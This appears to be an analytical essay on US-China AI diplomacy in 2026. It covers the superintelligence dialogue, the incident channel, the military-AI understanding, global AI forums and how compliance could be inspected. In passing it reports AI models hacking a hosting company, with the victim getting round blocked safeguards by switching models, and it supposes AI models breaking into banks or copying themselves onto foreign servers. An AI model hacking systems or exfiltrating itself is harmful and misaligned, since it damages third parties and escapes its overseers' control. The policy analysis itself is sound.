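The September accounts agree on the two main results, the dialogue and the channel, but differ on what to call the technology. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The name hardly matters in itself, but the difference shows that when American officials announce a joint agreement, Beijing does not always publish the same thing.

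According to the Chinese list, the two militaries also want to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum isn't specific to AI, but if a drone malfunctioned near Taiwan, it could be more useful than the AI channel because military officers would presumably be the ones communicating.

### Shenzhen and the understanding on military AI

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover the best ways to evaluate and test advanced models before their release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

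Six days later Washington released its rule on overseas data centres, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in several ways that don't all mean the same thing. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit. He then said that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a major operation unless a human is involved. Under the last version, a general could order an attack and let thousands of drones choose their own targets.

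The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. This was a recommendation rather than a report of an agreement, and the action plan the two countries did agree to draw up is for the relationship as a whole.

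A subject's absence from one of these accounts is only weak evidence that it never came up. The shorter version leaves out Trump's call for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, which appears in a longer version, Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Neither version mentions the new chip rule, although both leaders must have had it in mind.

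Trump and Xi quite likely discussed the matter without either objecting. But Beijing does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's version by 6 December, so nobody can hold China to it. The American commitment is not much firmer, because it rests on a television interview with Bessent, who as treasury secretary has no authority over the armed forces. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted in late November that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

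### Whether the dialogue has met, and who would answer an alert

The SI Dialogue may already have met once, depending on what counts as a meeting. China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the first dialogue on AI had taken place during the trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments also wrote of the "next" exchange, which suggests an earlier one. But that meeting came before the leaders formally agreed on the dialogue, and AI was one subject among many.

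The session due in November had not taken place by the 17th, and neither government appears to have announced one by 6 December. The two governments could argue that the leaders' discussion in Shenzhen was the promised exchange. But that discussion was probably short, and there is no sign that technical experts compared ways of testing models, which Bessent had led people to expect.

Even less is known about the incident channel. The White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what each side would have to report. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

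An incident in the summer of 2026 shows why the threshold for reporting matters. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to defend itself after the safeguards on closed American models had blocked its requests. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington's duty to warn Beijing could have depended on whether the rules counted damage, the models' behaviour, or only harm to the state. A low threshold would flood the channel with minor reports, and a high one might leave it unused until a crisis.

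An alert also has to be believable. Suppose an American AI model breaks into several Chinese banks, and Beijing at first considers an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. If Washington would send an alert after 80 per cent of accidents, but would also send a false one to cover up 60 per cent of attacks, an alert should raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50 to 57 per cent. If Washington had to include computer logs that were hard to fake, and false alerts therefore followed only 10 per cent of attacks, the estimate would rise to 89 per cent.

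In the second case, Beijing should also lower its estimate of the chance of an accident, to 18 per cent, if no alert came. A good channel that was left unstaffed could therefore be worse than no channel, because an honest government that failed to send a warning would look guilty.

After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A China-US Focus commentary written before the two governments agreed on the AI channel questioned the value of such a hotline because of problems with earlier ones.

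Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. But even long-running talks can be suspended when they are most needed. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024.

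### What each result asks of the two governments

The table below grades each result by its depth, whether the other side can check compliance, and whether the arrangement has lasted through a dispute. Depth, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom define it, is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

| Result | What each side gives up | Whether the other can check | Friction so far |
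|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear statement (2024)** | Nothing that either military is known to have wanted | No, because nuclear command systems are secret | The Geneva channel lapsed, but neither side appears to have withdrawn the statement |
| **SI Dialogue** | Officials' time | Yes, each can see whether the other attends | The leaders met after the November chip rule, but no separate session is known |
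| **Incident channel** | Some secrecy about its own failures | Partly, if it discovers an incident that the other did not report | Untested |
| **Exchanges on testing** | Some knowledge of how it tests models | Partly, by running the same tests on released models | Expected by Bessent, but not known to have begun |
| **Human involvement in military decisions** | Perhaps nothing, on the narrowest version | No | Too recent to judge, and unconfirmed by Beijing |

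All five are shallow as they stand. The military understanding may demand the least, though it sounds the most ambitious. A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, already required that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and few generals in either country would want a machine to start a major operation on its own. A promise to have a person approve each target would demand much more, particularly of the Pentagon, which has requested tens of billions of dollars for autonomous weapons, and of Chinese officers who may expect to fight against those weapons.

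The incident channel could become deeper than the rest. An honest report of a serious failure might reveal what a secret model can do, embarrass a leading company and give the other side an excuse for sanctions. The United States has the more capable models, so it would probably have more incidents of new and alarming kinds to report. China would have to overcome a strong habit of official secrecy to report its own.

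Exchanges on testing are harder to judge. Much of the knowledge about testing is already public, since American testers publish results for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. The exchanges would demand more of each government if it discussed dangerous abilities in its own companies' unreleased models. MacCarthy and Schonander prefer to begin with a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. The autumn talks have roughly followed that advice, which makes them easier to continue but limits what they can achieve.

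Trump and Xi met in November 2026 despite mild friction over the chip rule and the spying allegations around Nvidia. Both governments have called off meetings over disputes before. In February 2023 Washington postponed its secretary of state's visit to Beijing because of the balloon, and in July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. But the 2026 meeting is little evidence of how much either government values the talks on AI, because Trump and Xi also had tariffs and rare earths to discuss and Xi was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

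### Cheap talk, shared fear or the start of an institution

An offensive realist can point out that neither government has given up any power. Washington kept chips out of the talks and tightened its controls three days before the leaders met. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In the summer, some Chinese commentators said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage, according to Asia Times. In the realist view, each side uses the talks to look responsible, learn about the other and perhaps slow it down.

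This reading is less good at explaining why Washington proposed an alert system that could expose the failures of its own companies. Bessent may have risked nothing by proposing it because he never expected to send an embarrassing alert. If he meant it, the United States offered to give its rival useful information even though it was the leading power.

Defensive realists would explain the talks by a growing fear of accidents. In Geneva the Chinese delegates reportedly treated runaway AI as a theoretical problem, but in September and November 2026 Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. Models became far more capable in between, and Xiao, at Tsinghua, cites a growing number of incidents involving the most advanced systems. Rivals can share this fear without trusting each other. Sarah Kreps, the political scientist who doubted the value of slowing down, told ABC News in *Is the world safer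 from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

Xi's words could also be public relations. As Roytburg noted, they closely resembled what speakers had told the UN Security Council a day earlier, and they let Beijing look like the responsible party. If both governments were frightened, they should also have quickly decided who would answer calls on the channel. More than two months after agreeing on it, they had not publicly named anyone, though they may have done so in secret.

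Institutionalists would find the sequence of meetings most encouraging. A proposal in September became an agreement within a week, and in November Bessent was already talking about testing methods. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the September results as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The AI talks are also part of the same process as the trade talks, so negotiators could link the two later.

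The fate of the Geneva channel is a reason to doubt this optimism. Keohane expected institutions to be easier to maintain than to create, but this one disappeared with the administration that created it. Its successor depends heavily on Bessent, He Lifeng and two presidents who happened to schedule four meetings in one year. Washington has also limited how far the dialogue may grow. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said it must not "drift toward global governance".

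Offensive realism needs the fewest assumptions to explain the record so far, because it allows for any agreement that doesn't change the balance of power. But it doesn't explain why the two governments revived the talks in 2026 rather than 2025, when they were also rivals. Fear of accidents explains the timing better. The institutionalist reading is still mostly a forecast.

### What the next year would have to show

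Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit, at Trump's golf club near Miami. They will reportedly discuss trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side and the future of the tariff truce. In September they extended the truce by two months, and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule was renewed for a similarly short period. A statement on AI from the Miami meeting would be most useful if both governments published the same text, especially on military decisions.

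The two leaders may meet less often after Miami, which would better test whether the dialogue depends on summits. If officials and technical experts meet regularly in 2027 without a summit to prepare for, the dialogue will have started to look like an institution. A schedule, named offices and a shared definition of an incident would help, but they would not be enough by themselves, because governments can staff an office that does nothing.

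A quarrel between the two governments would be more revealing, and one could come early in 2027, when the suspension of the Affiliates Rule and the grace period for existing overseas data centres both end. If either event leads to a new round of controls and the AI talks stop, the talks will have been too weak to matter much. If the talks continue, that would favour institutionalism over defensive realism only if one government had wanted to leave but stayed for something the talks provided, such as the other side's test results.

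The clearest evidence would come from a serious incident that only one side knew about. For example, a Chinese laboratory might find that an unreleased model had copied itself onto American servers. An offensive realist would expect Beijing to keep quiet unless Washington was likely to find out anyway. A defensive realist would expect Beijing to warn Washington if it feared that the Americans might mistake the accident for an attack, whatever the state of the talks. An institutionalist would expect a warning to be more likely if Washington had sent honest warnings before.

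The same predictions would apply if an American laboratory's model turned up on Chinese servers. One alert would not show which prediction is right, but a dozen might show whether governments report incidents they cannot hide, incidents that could start a war, or the kinds of incidents the other side has reported in the past. Both governments would probably keep such alerts secret, so outsiders might have to wait years for the evidence.

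Any effect of the military understanding would be easier to see. If the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army each published an order listing which actions need a person's approval, and the orders were stricter than their existing rules, that would be real restraint. Defensive realists would expect each to do this for its own safety even if the other did not. Institutionalists would expect the orders to become stricter as the two militaries found ways to show each other they were complying. If both militaries instead let machines do more without a person's approval while their leaders repeated the promise, the offensive realists would have been right to call it empty.

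## Global AI forums and the problem of checking compliance

American and Chinese officials also meet in wider forums, where other countries want a say in how AI develops. Governments have signed many declarations there since 2023, but none sets a binding limit on American or Chinese AI.

| Forum | United States | China | What it requires | Known effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley summit (2023)** | Signed | Signed | Nothing specific | Hard to separate from existing plans |
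| **Seoul summit (2024)** | Signed | Did not sign | Companies publish plans for severe risks | Several published their first plans |
| **Two UN resolutions (2024)** | Sponsored one, co-sponsored the other | Sponsored one, co-sponsored the other | Nothing binding | None known |
| **Paris summit (2025)** | Refused to sign | Signed | Nothing binding | None known |
| **New Delhi summit (2026)** | Endorsed | Endorsed | Voluntary cooperation | None known |
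| **UN scientific panel and dialogue** | Voted against the panel's membership | Supports both | Reports and discussions | Too early to judge |
| **World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026)** | Not a member | Founder | No known limit on members' AI | Training places promised |
| **Paris Call (November 2026)** | Attended, did not sign | Did not sign | Voluntary testing, shutdown and warning measures | Too early to judge |
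| **Geneva weapons conference (November 2026)** | Resisted binding rules, then joined the consensus | Joined the consensus | Two more years of talks | None known |

### Summits and UN resolutions

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. Getting both rivals to sign was an achievement, but the declaration contained no specific commitments.

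The Seoul summit of May 2024 had a clearer effect, though on companies rather than governments. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish how they would assess severe risks and what they would do if they could not control those risks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first such plans around the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. The public promise and its deadline probably made some difference, although a few companies had published similar plans before Seoul.

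In Paris, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Vice-President JD Vance's warning there that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Washington and Beijing both supported it, as one would expect, since it required little of them.

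In 2024, the United States and China cooperated at the United Nations by co-sponsoring each other's nonbinding resolutions on AI. The General Assembly adopted the American resolution, on safe and trustworthy AI, in March and the Chinese one, on helping poorer countries use AI, in July. But in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries that voted against the membership of a new UN scientific panel on AI. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence and a separate Global Dialogue lets governments discuss it, although neither body can make rules.

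The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Bessent had proposed the US-China incident channel three days before the meeting, so the idea almost certainly did not come from there. At the meeting, the United States rejected international controls on AI and China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

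### A Chinese organisation, a French declaration and a weapons conference

China now has its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries founded it on 16 July 2026, a year after Beijing proposed it. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Its stated aim is to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions no limits on what members may build. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). The courses could change what some of those countries do with AI, but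 they don't restrain China.

French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives six governments and ten companies. Developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training, and to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies also promised to share warnings of serious incidents.

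Stanciuc notes that the declaration's signatories set no shared limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed, although Bessent took part in the discussion. Two leading American laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed, but Google, Meta and the Chinese laboratories did not.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, where he also met Xi, Trump said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to the White House press pool reports quoted in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Europa Press' *Trump rechaza cualquier "regulación globalista" sobre la IA* (2026) instead reports that he rejected "globalist" regulation. A president who opposes only globalist rules could still accept strict American ones. Whichever wording is accurate, he would be unlikely to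 sign a binding global agreement.

Two days later a UN weapons conference in Geneva ended with members agreeing only to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. These weapons can choose and attack targets without a person's approval. The 128 members of the conference's treaty decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Fifty countries had wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a binding agreement, while the United States preferred to let each country set its own controls, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weak result to American and Russian opposition.

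China has sounded more willing to accept a ban, but on terms that would require it to give up little. In 2018 it supported banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development. It defined them as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, which is so narrow that it covers only weapons few militaries would want. The Geneva decision doesn't affect what either country may build. The Pentagon set its deadline for the new Autonomous Warfare Command nine days later.

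### Institutions at work or power politics

A realist would say that each government supports the forums it can lead and avoids those that might restrain it. The United States has the best models, so it has the most to lose from limits. China is behind, so shared governance would give it some influence over American companies, and it would give up little in return. Beijing can also use WAICO to win friends by offering training places. China Economic Review, citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape the rules outside the UN system. Two of its founders, Brazil and Indonesia, are among the five countries that the American chip rule of November 2026 singled out for licensing. The rule was about data centres, but it may have given both countries another reason to want a Chinese partner.

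This reading does not easily explain the change in American policy. In 2024 Washington sponsored one UN resolution on AI and co-sponsored China's, and two years later it opposed even a panel of experts. The president changed in between, while the American lead changed much less than the policy did. A realist might also have expected Washington to write global rules while it was ahead.

Institutionalists can point to the Seoul promises, which had some influence on companies, and to later agreements that build on earlier ones. The Paris Call, for example, refers to the Seoul commitments and to an existing network of government testing institutes. Participation in the forums also overlaps. Brazil helped found WAICO and was one of seven countries that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons, and the UN secretary-general attended WAICO's signing ceremony. But institutionalists lack a case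 in which the American or Chinese government gave up something valuable because of one of these forums.

Another explanation, from Abiri, is that officials and companies in both countries have persuaded themselves that safety rules would make them lose the race. On this view, the declarations are weak because of a mistaken belief, which better evidence about the effects of regulation could change. That seems too optimistic about Washington, where companies have a financial interest in the belief whether or not it is true.

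Power politics explains more of what the two governments have done so far. That would change if either accepted a burdensome rule from a forum it did not lead.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

Even two governments that wanted a deeper agreement would have to check compliance, since hidden cheating makes restraint much harder to sustain. *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains why checking is much easier for some technologies than for others. Their theory considers a technology's distinguishability, which is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and its integration, which is how widely it has spread through the economy and the armed forces.

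Inspectors need to see more to catch a cheat when distinguishability is poor, and they learn more secrets from everything they see when integration is high. Suppose they have to visit 20 per cent of the relevant sites when military uses are easy to recognise and 80 per cent when they are not. Suppose also that visiting each 10 per cent of the sites exposes 0.2 units of the host country's secrets if the technology is isolated, and 1 unit if it is widely integrated. The table shows the total units exposed, with an example of each combination.

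| | Isolated technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | 0.4 (missiles in hardened silos) | 2 (warships and military aircraft) |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | 1.6 (nuclear fuel and reactors) | 8 (AI models and hacking tools) |

If mutual restraint is worth 5 to each country, both should accept inspections in every case except the last, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" for arms control. The figures are invented, but they show why nuclear inspections were possible. A reactor can serve both peaceful and military purposes, but an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the host's tanks or banks.

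In their 2025 paper on AGI, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe write that AI's pervasiveness creates insurmountable barriers to cooperation "regardless of political conditions". This claim is too strong, because both governments should accept inspections if they came to fear a catastrophe so much that restraint would benefit them more than inspections would harm them. A method that caught cheating while revealing less would also make cooperation easier.

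AI chips, data centres and models are not equally hard to inspect:

- **Chips** are widely integrated, and their military use is hard to recognise. But they are physical objects from a small number of advanced factories, so inspectors could try to count them.
- **Data centres** are conspicuous when they are large, because of their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Their purpose is much harder to see. One site may work for banks, researchers and the armed forces, and an inspector inside might learn about all of them.
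- **Models** are the worst case, because their uses are just as ambiguous and someone can copy one onto a few drives.

All of this assumes an agreement that forbids military uses and allows civilian ones. If the two countries limited the size of every training run instead, inspectors would only have to measure how much compute a developer used, whatever the purpose. But such a limit would also hold back models meant for hospitals and factories, where Chinese policymakers reportedly want AI most.

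### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no cabins, for example, so a navy could hide missiles on what looks like an ordinary cargo vessel. But they think governments can choose to make military technology easier to distinguish from civilian technology. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in remote underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could easily tell them apart.

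They therefore propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies. Its members would require military AI to carry a digital mark that inspectors could verify, or to run on separate hardware. Members would supply military AI to outsiders only if they accepted the same standards. Companies would have commercial reasons to join. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

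The digital mark would identify only the military systems of governments that obeyed the rules. A government that wanted to hide a system would leave the mark off. Inspectors would then have to search civilian computers to find it, which is the intrusion the cartel is supposed to avoid. Vaynman and Volpe could answer with their example of Iran, which found it harder to conceal nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections. But that example depends on inspectors already having some access.

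The two authors say their proposal would fail if secret cheating brought a large or lasting advantage, or if the first country to build AGI could eliminate its rivals. They expect the United States and China to remain roughly level, and they doubt that one country could set the rules alone, because AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need specialised factories. The record on chips suggests otherwise, since Huawei's output is far behind Nvidia's and AI developers depend on a handful of factories. This gives the United States more power over AI than the two authors allow, and makes chips the best place to begin checking an agreement.

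### What inspectors could detect

| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss | Secrets exposed | What governments or researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Counting chips** | Large hidden stocks | What the chips are doing | Few, mainly customers and locations | Export licences and customs records, with heavy smuggling |
| **Watching data centres** | Very large sites and heavy use | Small or scattered sites, and the purpose of the work | Few from outside, more from meters inside | Satellite and power estimates, and American rules on identifying users |
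| **Inspecting models and code** | Banned training and dangerous abilities | Models that nobody declares | Potentially a laboratory's most valuable methods | Tests of released models, but no inspections between rivals |

Chip counts would have to start at the factories, because counting chips later is very inaccurate. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute in China is so wide that 26 projects of 50,000 H100s each could go undetected.

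For chips that a country does declare, inspectors would not have to examine all of them. In a 2023 proposal, the researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later compare the snapshots with the developer's records. If a share *f* of the chips took part in a banned project and inspectors checked *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of them would be

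1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 20,000 of a million chips had taken part, *f* would be 0.02, and checking 150 chips would expose the project 95 per cent of the time. The method works only if nobody can falsify the snapshots, and it does not cover chips that a government never declared.

Tracking devices inside chips could reveal smuggling, but the two governments would have to trust whoever made them. When Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025, they cited American lawmakers' calls to build location tracking into exported chips. Beijing could see a device that reports a chip's location as a tool for spying on the chip's user or switching the chip off. A jointly designed device would be easier to accept but slower to develop.

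Data-centre monitoring is less intrusive because much of it can happen from a distance. Satellites can photograph construction, and electricity use shows roughly how many chips are running. Meters on the cables inside might distinguish training, in which thousands of chips exchange data constantly, from answering customers' questions, in which they mostly work in smaller groups. Developers could respond by spreading a project over many sites, though this would slow it somewhat. The identity checks in the American rule of November 2026 will provide some experience of monitoring, but they are one government's restriction on its rival, and nobody is checking American data centres in return.

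Chip counts and data-centre monitoring become less effective as training takes less compute. If better techniques cut the compute needed for a given result to a sixth each year, a model that needs 50,000 chips today will need about 8,300 next year and 1,400 the year after. The two countries would have to keep lowering any limit on training, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects. Both methods are therefore most useful for an agreement about the next few years and the largest models.

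Inspecting the models themselves would show what they can do, which matters most, but it could also reveal to a rival how they were built. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a similar problem when they developed equipment to check plutonium from weapons. The equipment hid its measurements and would have shown inspectors only a green or red light. They built prototypes but never put the system into use. An AI version might run agreed tests on a sealed computer and report only whether a model had passed. Both countries would have to trust the computer, and the tests would not show whether a laboratory had submitted its best model.

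Either country can test the other's released models without permission, as American testers did with Kimi K3. Such tests don't reveal the developer's secrets, but they can't detect a dangerous model before its release.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A government might accept more intrusive checks if it got something valuable in return. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Stafford and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model in *The IAEA Solution* to examine whether a similar bargain could prevent a race for AI. In their version, the country that is behind gives up one dangerous line of research, and the leader shares some of its other discoveries.

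Sharing technology could persuade China not to race even where money would not. Suppose racing is worth 5 to China, and the United States offers it 2 a year to stay out. After two years China has fallen too far behind to threaten a race, so the United States stops paying. China would have received only 4, and if it foresees this, it will refuse. A single large payment also fails, because China could take the money and race anyway. Shared discoveries keep China close enough to start racing again, which gives the United States a continuing reason to keep its word.

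Whether the bargain works depends on the gap between the two countries. If early advances in AI bring little benefit, a leader can persuade a rival that is far enough behind to stay out. If those advances are valuable and the prize for finishing first is large, the rival has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. Export controls that widened the American lead could therefore leave Washington with less reason to bargain. Stafford and Trager also find that some bargains survive imperfect monitoring. A leader may be unable to hide everything, partly because it would have to forgo the profits from any discovery it kept secret.

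The nuclear bargain is encouraging but hard to interpret. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager think civilian nuclear assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without them, but they accept that American and Soviet protection of allies also mattered. Some scholars think the assistance helped spread weapons technology.

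That danger is greater with AI. A country can run a power reactor without learning how to build a bomb, but a better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train a hacking model. The United States would have to find discoveries to share that China valued but that did little to advance the research China had given up. Methods for testing models and repairing software are fairly safe to share, but probably not valuable enough to persuade China to accept much restraint. Advanced chips would be worth far more to China, but they would also help it with the training that an agreement would be meant to limit, unless they came with monitoring that Beijing accepted.

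Neither government has tried such a bargain, and Washington kept chips out of the September 2026 talks on AI. WAICO will offer training to poorer countries, but it doesn't appear to require them to give anything up.
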